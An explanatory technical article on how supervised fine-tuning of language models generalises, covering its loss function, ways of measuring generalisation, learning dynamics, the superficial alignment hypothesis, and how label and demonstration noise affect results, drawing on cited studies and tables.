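# Generalisation of supervised fine-tuning in language models: noise sensitivity and overfitting

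## What is supervised fine-tuning, and how is its generalisation measured?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each response given its prompt. Developers use SFT to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to teach it a narrow task such as answering support tickets, or to train a weaker model on reasoning written by a stronger one. No set of demonstrations covers everything that users will later ask, so the value of SFT depends on generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on prompts that were not in the training data. Demonstrations also contain mistakes, which the model may learn to reproduce.

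### From pretraining to a finished assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = p_\theta(w_1)\; p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\; p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

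Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_n$ is the last, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to an enormous amount of writing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights), were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned many facts and continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,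 gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because the prompt looks like the start of a list of questions. After SFT, the same model answers "Paris".

Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually starts with SFT. Olmo 3, for example, went through SFT, then preference-based training, then reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards.

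Preference-based training learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, using a loss described in a later section. Unlike plain SFT, both methods use rejected responses as well as chosen ones.

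In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses to a set of problems, and a program checks each one, for example by testing whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful responses more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish RL from SFT partly by where the responses come from. SFT averages its loss over a fixed set of demonstrations, while RL averages a reward over on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. RLHF also uses RL, but its signal comes from comparisons, so it belongs with preference-based training.

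Developers do not always follow the usual order of stages. In Lambert's history, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 demonstrations, then a reward model and RL. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between SFT and RL, with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, a long run of RL, SFT on about 800,000 samples and more RL. Some 2026 recipes train several specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and then merge their skills into one model. The phrase "model after SFT" can therefore refer to models with quite different training histories.

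A base model may already have been trained on instruction data before SFT. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included such data, along with written reasoning, in the middle stage of training. A gain after SFT on such a model may come partly from that earlier training. Lambert argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, though he expects this to hold only for light recipes and not for frontier models with heavy RL.

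### The loss and the settings around it

SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the data. Written with a mask that picks out the tokens to learn from, as in *CODEBLOCK* (2026), the loss over a set $D$ of demonstrations is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{k} m_k \bigl[-\ln p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its response, $y_k$ is token $k$ of that response, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before that token. The mask $m_k$ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not, and $N$ is the number of tokens that count; in ordinary SFT every response token does. This quantity is the cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood.

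If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is the average, 1.07, and most of it comes from the one unlikely token. In training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's own earlier tokens, whereas in use it continues from tokens that it produced itself, including any errors. Jiang and colleagues connect this to an old problem in imitation learning, where small departures from the expert's behaviour compound.

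The sum includes only response tokens, though the model still sees the prompt as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an assistant has to write responses, and including the prompt in the loss uses some of the training signal on predicting users' questions. Leaving the prompt out is not always best. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) found that when responses were short, giving prompt tokens a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7 with the prompt left out of the loss and 39.4 with it included, a small gap from a single comparison.

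Three more settings recur in almost every experiment. The first is the number of epochs, or passes through the whole training set. The second is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights; according to Lambert, SFT typically uses a rate 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining does. The third is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains an addition to it, giving $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with rank 64 trains about half a million weights instead of about 16.8 million.

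*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at the company Baseten, using nine models and four customer datasets. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on unseen demonstrations in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage.

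### Four measurements of generalisation

"The model generalises" can refer to at least four measurements. We can illustrate the difference with a model that learns to add from demonstrations, each pairing a prompt such as "372 + 158 =" with its response, "530".

- Held-out loss is the SFT loss on demonstrations that stayed out of training. The model writes nothing; one only reads off the probabilities that it gives to the reference response.
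- Accuracy on new problems of the same kind is the share of fresh sums, no longer than those in training, for which the model itself writes the right answer.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same count on problems that differ from the training data in a stated way, for example sums with more digits.
- Retention is how well the model still does things it could do before, such as writing a summary within a word limit.

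In the addition experiment, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*) fine-tuned several models on sums of up to a given number of digits and tested them on longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was correct. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
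|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

Llama-3.2-1B appears to have learned to add if it is tested only on sums of up to fifteen digits, but it almost never succeeds with sixteen. This limit is not fixed for such models. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B explicit information about which column each digit belongs to, its three scores rose to 91.80%, 72.85% and 34.20%. They also acknowledge that longer sums test both the ability to represent a long number and the ability to add, so one cannot tell from a score of zero which ability failed.

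The difference that makes a test OOD can be trivial. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny model from scratch on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model got 92% of them right in the trained layout and 0.08% when the same sums had an extra leading zero, as in "049+007=0056". The arithmetic was identical in both tests, so the change in layout alone caused the failure. However, this was not SFT, and the 92% measures recall of sums the model had seen in training.

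The same work shows how a held-out test can be too easy. Shintani set aside a random fifth of the sums and gave the rest to a baseline that only looks up digit-by-digit rules. The baseline scored 100% on the held-out sums because the training sums contained every rule it needed. It scored zero on another split, which withheld sums with long chains of carries. A random held-out set mostly measures accuracy on problems of the same kind as the training problems, even if an author labels it OOD.

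Held-out loss and accuracy can move differently because loss depends on the probability the model gives each correct token, while accuracy depends only on whether the answer is right. If a model already gets a test item wrong and further training cuts the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.0001, the loss on that token rises from 2.3 to 9.2 but accuracy doesn't change. A long solution can also have a low average loss and still fail because of one bad step.

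How well held-out loss predicts task performance depends on what is being compared. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a fixed model, dataset and choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning, lower held-out loss went with better task scores from an automated judge, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). This relationship did not hold between model families. On some datasets, untuned Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but did worse on the task. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between accuracy and held-out perplexity, a form of held-out loss, across its many post-trained variants. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate with a standard optimiser lowered the held-out loss of an 8-billion-parameter model but also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Held-out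 loss seems a fair guide for choosing between runs of one recipe on clean data, but a weak one for most other purposes.

Retention must be tested separately, because the other three would not reveal a loss elsewhere. After their longest training runs, O'Neill and colleagues scored each model on the three customer tasks it had not been trained on. Every one of those scores was, on average, lower than the untuned model's, by between 0.05 and 0.44.

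### Noise, memorisation and overfitting

Training data can contain two kinds of noise. Label noise means wrong target answers, such as a demonstration that gives 520 for 372 + 158. Demonstration noise means flaws inside a longer response. For example, a worked solution to the same problem might drop a carry and still end on 530, leave out a step, or go wrong only in the last line. The two kinds might act differently because the loss is a sum over the response's tokens. A wrong answer is the entire target in a bare-answer demonstration, but contributes only one or two terms to the loss in a 300-token worked solution.

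Memorisation means reproducing training targets token by token, whether or not performance on new data suffers. It can be the goal of fine-tuning, as when a firm trains a model on its product codes so that the model reproduces them exactly.

A model overfits when fitting the training data further makes its performance on new data worse, and a claim of overfitting must name the measure that got worse. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 demonstrations for one, two, four or eight epochs. Held-out loss was lowest by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. The judge's scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight epochs, though elsewhere the paper more cautiously reports no improvement. Retention got worse in about half the cases. For example, one 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether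 models follow instructions, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The eight-epoch models therefore overfit by held-out loss but not by task score. The task score may overstate their performance, because the company had refined the training responses until they passed the same judge.

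## How does the training loss make a model imitate its data?

The SFT loss is a sum over response tokens, so one token is enough to show what a demonstration does to a model. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the demonstration's next token is $y$, the loss at this position is

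$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target's own logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

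The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction. The target's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the target's predicted probability, and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's current probability.

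In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column shows the probabilities after each logit moves by a tenth of its gradient.

| Target | Loss | Gradient | Probabilities after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third token | 2.30 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 |
| First token | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.710, 0.193, 0.097 |

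The model gave the first token a probability of 0.7 and the third only 0.1, so the third gets a correction three times as large (0.9 against 0.3). The correction can't exceed 1, though. Cutting the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 quadruples the loss but only raises the correction to its logit from 0.9 to 0.9999. A very unlikely token therefore gets only a slightly larger correction than a moderately unlikely one, even though its loss is much higher.

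The formula does not depend on whether the target is true. Suppose a model is confident that 372 + 158 is 530 and is trained on a demonstration that gives 520. The wrong digit produces nearly the largest possible correction, as would a correct digit in a product code the model has never seen. A low probability can mean that the token carries information the model lacks or that the token is a mistake, and plain SFT treats both alike. Some of the reweighted losses in a later section change how much such tokens count.

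### Matching the whole distribution

Over many demonstrations, these corrections push the model towards the frequencies in the data. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrations for prompt $x$ that have response $y$. The average loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln p_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

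The entropy depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Minimising the SFT loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

If 90% of the demonstrations for 372 + 158 give 530 and 10% give 520, the model reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.325, by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave 530 a probability of 0.99 would be better at arithmetic, but its loss would be higher, at 0.470. The gradient also leads to 0.9 and 0.1, where the pushes on the logit of 530 cancel. Out of every ten demonstrations, nine push it up by 0.1 each and one pushes it down by 0.9.

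The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data. The model must therefore give some probability to all of it, including rare mistakes, an annotator's favourite phrases and a habit of answering in bulleted lists. The way the program picks tokens determines how much of this a user sees. In the arithmetic example, a program that always picks the most likely answer prints 530 every time, while one that samples from the probabilities prints 520 about one time in ten.

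Most SFT datasets contain only one response per prompt. For each of those prompts, $q$ assigns all its probability to that response, and a model can bring the loss to zero only by memorising every response exactly. The mixture of 90% and 10% then exists only across similar prompts. A model comes to reflect this mixture because it uses the same weights for all of them, at least until it has trained long enough to tell the prompts apart.

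### When the model continues from its own text

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, an imitation learning method in which a learner copies an expert's action in each situation the expert met. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The loss covers only prefixes from the demonstrations, but in use the model continues its own text. If it writes "2 + 8 = 11" and no demonstration contains that line, SFT has given it no direct training in what to write next.

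Small error rates matter more in long responses. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step when all earlier steps are correct, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 300 steps it is about 5%. In the worst case, one mistake ruins every later step, and a 100-step response contains 37 bad steps on average, compared with one if mistakes did not affect later steps. For small error rates $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, the average number of bad steps grows roughly as $\varepsilon T^2 / 2$ in the worst case and as $\varepsilon T$ if mistakes do not affect later steps.

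The expected share of flawless responses is 37%, but counting the other 63% as failures overstates the failure rate whenever a model can recover. Suppose that after a mistake the model has a 20% chance of correcting it at each later step. The share of responses that are off track at step 100 is then $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20)$, or about 5%, instead of 63%. The calculation also overstates the problem if it counts every departure from the demonstration as an error, since a synonym or a different order of steps does no harm.

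It can also understate the problem, because 1% is the error rate on correct prefixes, and the rate may be higher once the text has become unlike anything in training. Whether a model recovers from an error depends partly on the demonstrations. A dataset of clean solutions has no examples of someone noticing a mistake, so the model must learn to do this in pretraining or another training stage. Long chain-of-thought traces do have such examples, because they include checks and false starts.

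### How learning one response changes the others

The gradient above describes the token that the model is learning, but generalisation depends on how the same update changes the probabilities of other responses, including responses to other prompts. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) analyses these effects one update at a time.

Suppose the model takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on an input $x_u$ with target $y_u$. The step changes the weights, the new weights change the logits for some other input $x_o$, and the softmax turns the new logits into new probabilities. Applying the chain rule to each link gives

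$$\Delta \ln p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x_o) \; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient from the start of this section, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. It sets the size and direction of the push.
- $\mathcal{K} = \nabla_\theta z(x_o) \, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$ measures how far the two inputs depend on the same weights. If it is near zero, learning about $x_u$ leaves $x_o$ alone. Theorists call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.
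- $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$ subtracts the probability-weighted average from all the changes, because the probabilities have to keep adding up to one.

In the earlier example, with the third token as the target, the step changes the logits by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09. Subtracting their probability-weighted average of −0.044 gives changes in log-probability of −0.026, +0.024 and +0.134. The second token becomes slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell further. For another prompt with the same three probabilities and a $\mathcal{K}$ half as large, every change would be half as big.

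*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the role of $\mathcal{K}$ with a classifier of handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, the classifier also gave the label "4" more probability for an image of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Its predictions for an image of a 0 hardly changed.

In a language model, the input is the prompt together with the response so far, and the formula sums over every token of the learned response. This works because, during training, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the dataset's earlier response tokens, so no prediction depends on what the model itself would have written earlier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the formula by considering only the first token of the response. The formula is accurate for a single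 small step. Using it to explain a whole training run also requires assuming that the ranking of which inputs influence each other most stays fairly stable, which Ren checked on the digits.

In their main experiments, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, using only the responses that annotators preferred. They tracked the probability of several kinds of response to each of 500 training prompts.

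| Response, given a training prompt | Its log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The response that the model is learning | Rises throughout |
| Rephrasings of that response | Rises, then falls |
| A preferred response to some prompt outside the training set | Rises, then falls |
| The learned response with its words shuffled | Falls steadily |
| The learned response to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

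Ren explains these curves by two opposing effects. Learning a response raises the probability of similar responses through $\mathcal{K}$, but it also lowers the probability of every other response because probabilities must sum to one. A rephrasing is similar enough to rise at first. As the model assigns more probability to the exact wording, $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks, the upward effect weakens, and the rephrasing starts to lose probability. A shuffled response is too dissimilar to gain much at any point.

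SFT on good answers also makes some bad ones more likely. Responses that annotators rejected gained probability early in training because they resembled the preferred ones. Plain SFT has no term that lowers the probability of a particular response. DPO does, but lowering the probability of an unlikely response can cause a side effect called squeezing, which a later section covers.

The last row of the table is surprising, since training should not make an answer to question B more likely as an answer to question A. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise in the likelihood of B's answer to its resemblance to A's answer, and to training on B itself, which also affects responses to A when the two prompts are similar. They suggest that a model may therefore use phrases or facts from B's answer when it answers A. Ren gives the example of a programming assistant that calls a scikit-learn function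 named "fscore". No such function exists, but the word may well have appeared in forum posts about the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy.

Ren and Sutherland call this explanation hypothetical, and the evidence supports only part of it. Responses from outside the training set share the dataset's general style, yet their probabilities eventually fall, so a shared style alone cannot explain the steady rise for mismatched answers. However, the curves show probabilities, not what the models write. If the log-probability of a long mismatched answer rises from −300 to −250, the model will still practically never produce it in full. Any link between these curves and false statements by models much larger than 2.8 billion parameters is still a conjecture.

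### Does SFT teach more than style?

The same mechanics suggest that a model should learn the style of its demonstrations before their content. If every response opens by acknowledging the question, every demonstration makes that opening more likely, and these updates add up because the contexts are so alike. A particular fact, however, may occur in only one demonstration out of thousands. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports a similar difference in models fine-tuned on specialist texts rather than demonstrations. The models learned the topic and style of the new texts quickly, using little of their capacity. They learned facts more slowly and needed much more capacity to do so, and facts accounted for only a small part of the total change in probability.

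In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew a stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning teaches little besides style. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for the training that follows) teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough for alignment.

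To test it, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from community websites and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the responses uniform. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts and judged its response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. In a separate test, adding 30 example dialogues to the training data greatly improved its multi-turn conversation.

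These results show that 1,000 good demonstrations can turn a strong base model into a pleasant and capable assistant. They are weaker evidence about where its abilities come from, because nearly all of them are judgements of open-ended answers, and style heavily influences such judgements.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed in the same month how misleading such judgements can be. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported nearly matching it. Gudibande and colleagues did the same with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using a broad mix of conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, looked quite different:

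| Model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. For comparison, two samples from ChatGPT agreed 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in a tidy list like ChatGPT's, but the explanation was completely wrong.

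Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. They also warned that demonstrations from a much stronger model may teach a weaker one to guess confidently when it doesn't know the answer. Their reported learning rate of 0.002 is 200 times the one used for LIMA, and such large updates may have caused part of the drop from 17 to 10 by damaging what the base model knew. But the last column of the table shows that imitation helped when the demonstrations resembled the test. Training on only 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs closed more than a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and more than half for the 13B model. Few of those pairs can have contained the answers to the test questions, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer that kind of question.

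Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on benchmarks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of demonstrations for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples. It should soon have levelled off if a few examples were enough to bring out a model's full ability.

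They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations or 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K-trained model in 0.24%. This strong preference for the less accurate model reflects something other than mathematical ability, which weakens LIMA's preference results as evidence for the hypothesis.

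Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type to see why accuracy kept rising. About 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, much as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall with more data. They also report that the total number of mistakes follows reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics. These correlations add little to the evidence from sorting the errors, because every count falls as the data grows and each model contributes only a few points. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra is more reserved about the practical value of scaling up. He writes that a small amount of SFT gives a model the style of multi-step reasoning, and that further gains are marginal next to the cost of preparing the data.

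Other tests defined "superficial" by how little of the model had to change. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* got strong results from a base model without changing its weights, by putting instructions and a few examples in the prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only the last linear layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the toxicity score to zero, but accuracy on school mathematics rose by only 10 percentage points, to 14%, well short of the fully aligned model. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the change after pretraining is in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but that changes to reasoning may go deeper.

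These tests disagree partly because each one means something different by "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the weights for free:

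$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program has to contain everything else it needs, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of a LoRA adapter. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, so each program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found gives an upper bound on it.

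The programs started from checkpoints at the end of the first stage of pretraining, which solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K when given only the question. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. At that length, the best methods were mostly prompts with a few examples. With 151 kilobytes the model reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. By contrast, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 levelled off only at programs of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full copy of its weights.

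Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is compatible with the hypothesis on this measure. A few hundred bytes can bring a strong base model to a good score, but gaining the last few points or getting a good score from a weaker model can take far more. This measure also explains why changing only the last layer gave poor results, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues found other programs that were both shorter and more accurate.

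They also compared models before and after full post-training. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score almost no further. They take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks in this comparison, so practice on the same kinds of problem may explain part of the change.

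*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT may do more than bring out what a model could already do, because sufficiently good demonstrations may give it behaviour it would not have produced on its own. The gradient allows this, since a token with almost no probability gets nearly the largest possible correction. SFT can therefore train a model on a solution it would never have found by sampling, whereas RL can reinforce a successful response only after the model has produced one itself.

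## What happens when labels or demonstrations are wrong?

The SFT loss is computed the same way for correct and incorrect targets, so the harm from a mistake depends on how many other demonstrations contradict it and how much of the faulty demonstration is still correct.

### Random errors, systematic errors and memorisation

Suppose a model learns to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and an annotator flips each training label with probability 0.2. Among reviews the model cannot tell apart, 80% of the labels are right, so the best-fitting model gives the true label a probability of 0.8. As with the two answers to 372 + 158, the model's most probable label is always right, but a sampled label is wrong 20% of the time.

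Noise narrows the margin between the two labels' logits. At a flip rate of 20%, the true label's logit exceeds the other's by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At 40% the margin is 0.41, and at 50% it is zero.

A task with more possible answers can tolerate more noise, provided that the mistakes scatter. If a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong and the wrong ones spread evenly over the other $K-1$ answers, the true answer stays on top as long as

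$$1-\rho > \frac{\rho}{K-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For two labels the limit is 50%, and for the ten digits it is 90%. But if every wrong answer to 372 + 158 is 520, the limit drops to 50%, however many other answers are possible. Errors can also be concentrated on one kind of prompt. An annotator who misses sarcasm and marks every sarcastic review as positive might corrupt only 5% of a dataset. But the labels on sarcastic reviews are always wrong, so the model that fits the data best gets all of those reviews wrong, and more data from the same annotator would not help.

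More data does help with random flips, because the limits above assume an unlimited supply. If a model in effect takes a majority vote among similar training reviews, the vote comes out wrong this often:

| Similar reviews in training | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 15.4% |
| 101 | practically never | about 2% |

When a model memorises its training labels, the correct ones no longer outvote the wrong ones. With enough training, a model can use a restaurant's name or an unusual phrase to tell similar reviews apart and reproduce each label, including the flipped ones. In the extreme case, it gives a new review the label of the most similar training review, so it would be wrong 20% of the time even if it always picked its most likely answer.

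*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites two earlier studies of label noise. Liu and colleagues (2020) found that neural networks learn the clean pattern before they memorise noisy labels, so stopping training early can help. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT, an older language model, handled artificial label noise well but did much worse with realistic errors, which depend on the example.

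### Flipped labels and misspelt inputs

The paper's own experiments used GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French, with 10,000 to 20,000 demonstrations each. Label noise meant a flipped sentiment, an answer taken from another question, or an unrelated French sentence. Other experiments added noise only to the prompt, with typing errors in about 10% of the words or grammatical errors in about 15%. Each kind of noise affected 20%, 30% or 40% of the demonstrations, and the test data stayed clean.

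The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for question answering, and BLEU (overlap of word sequences with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% | 40% | Typing errors in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
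| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Typing errors in prompts barely matter, and grammatical errors matter even less. The loss is computed only on the response, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the errors, and it is still trained on the right answer to a mostly legible question.

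Wrong labels did more damage than the ideal case predicts. With 40% of labels flipped, the true sentiment is still the majority label, so the model should still learn it, yet Qwen2 scored not far above chance (50%). Translation held up much better in the two models that could translate at all, which fits the idea that scattered errors cancel. The question-answering results fit this idea less well, because random answers from other passages are also widely scattered, but they lowered Qwen2's score by 18 points.

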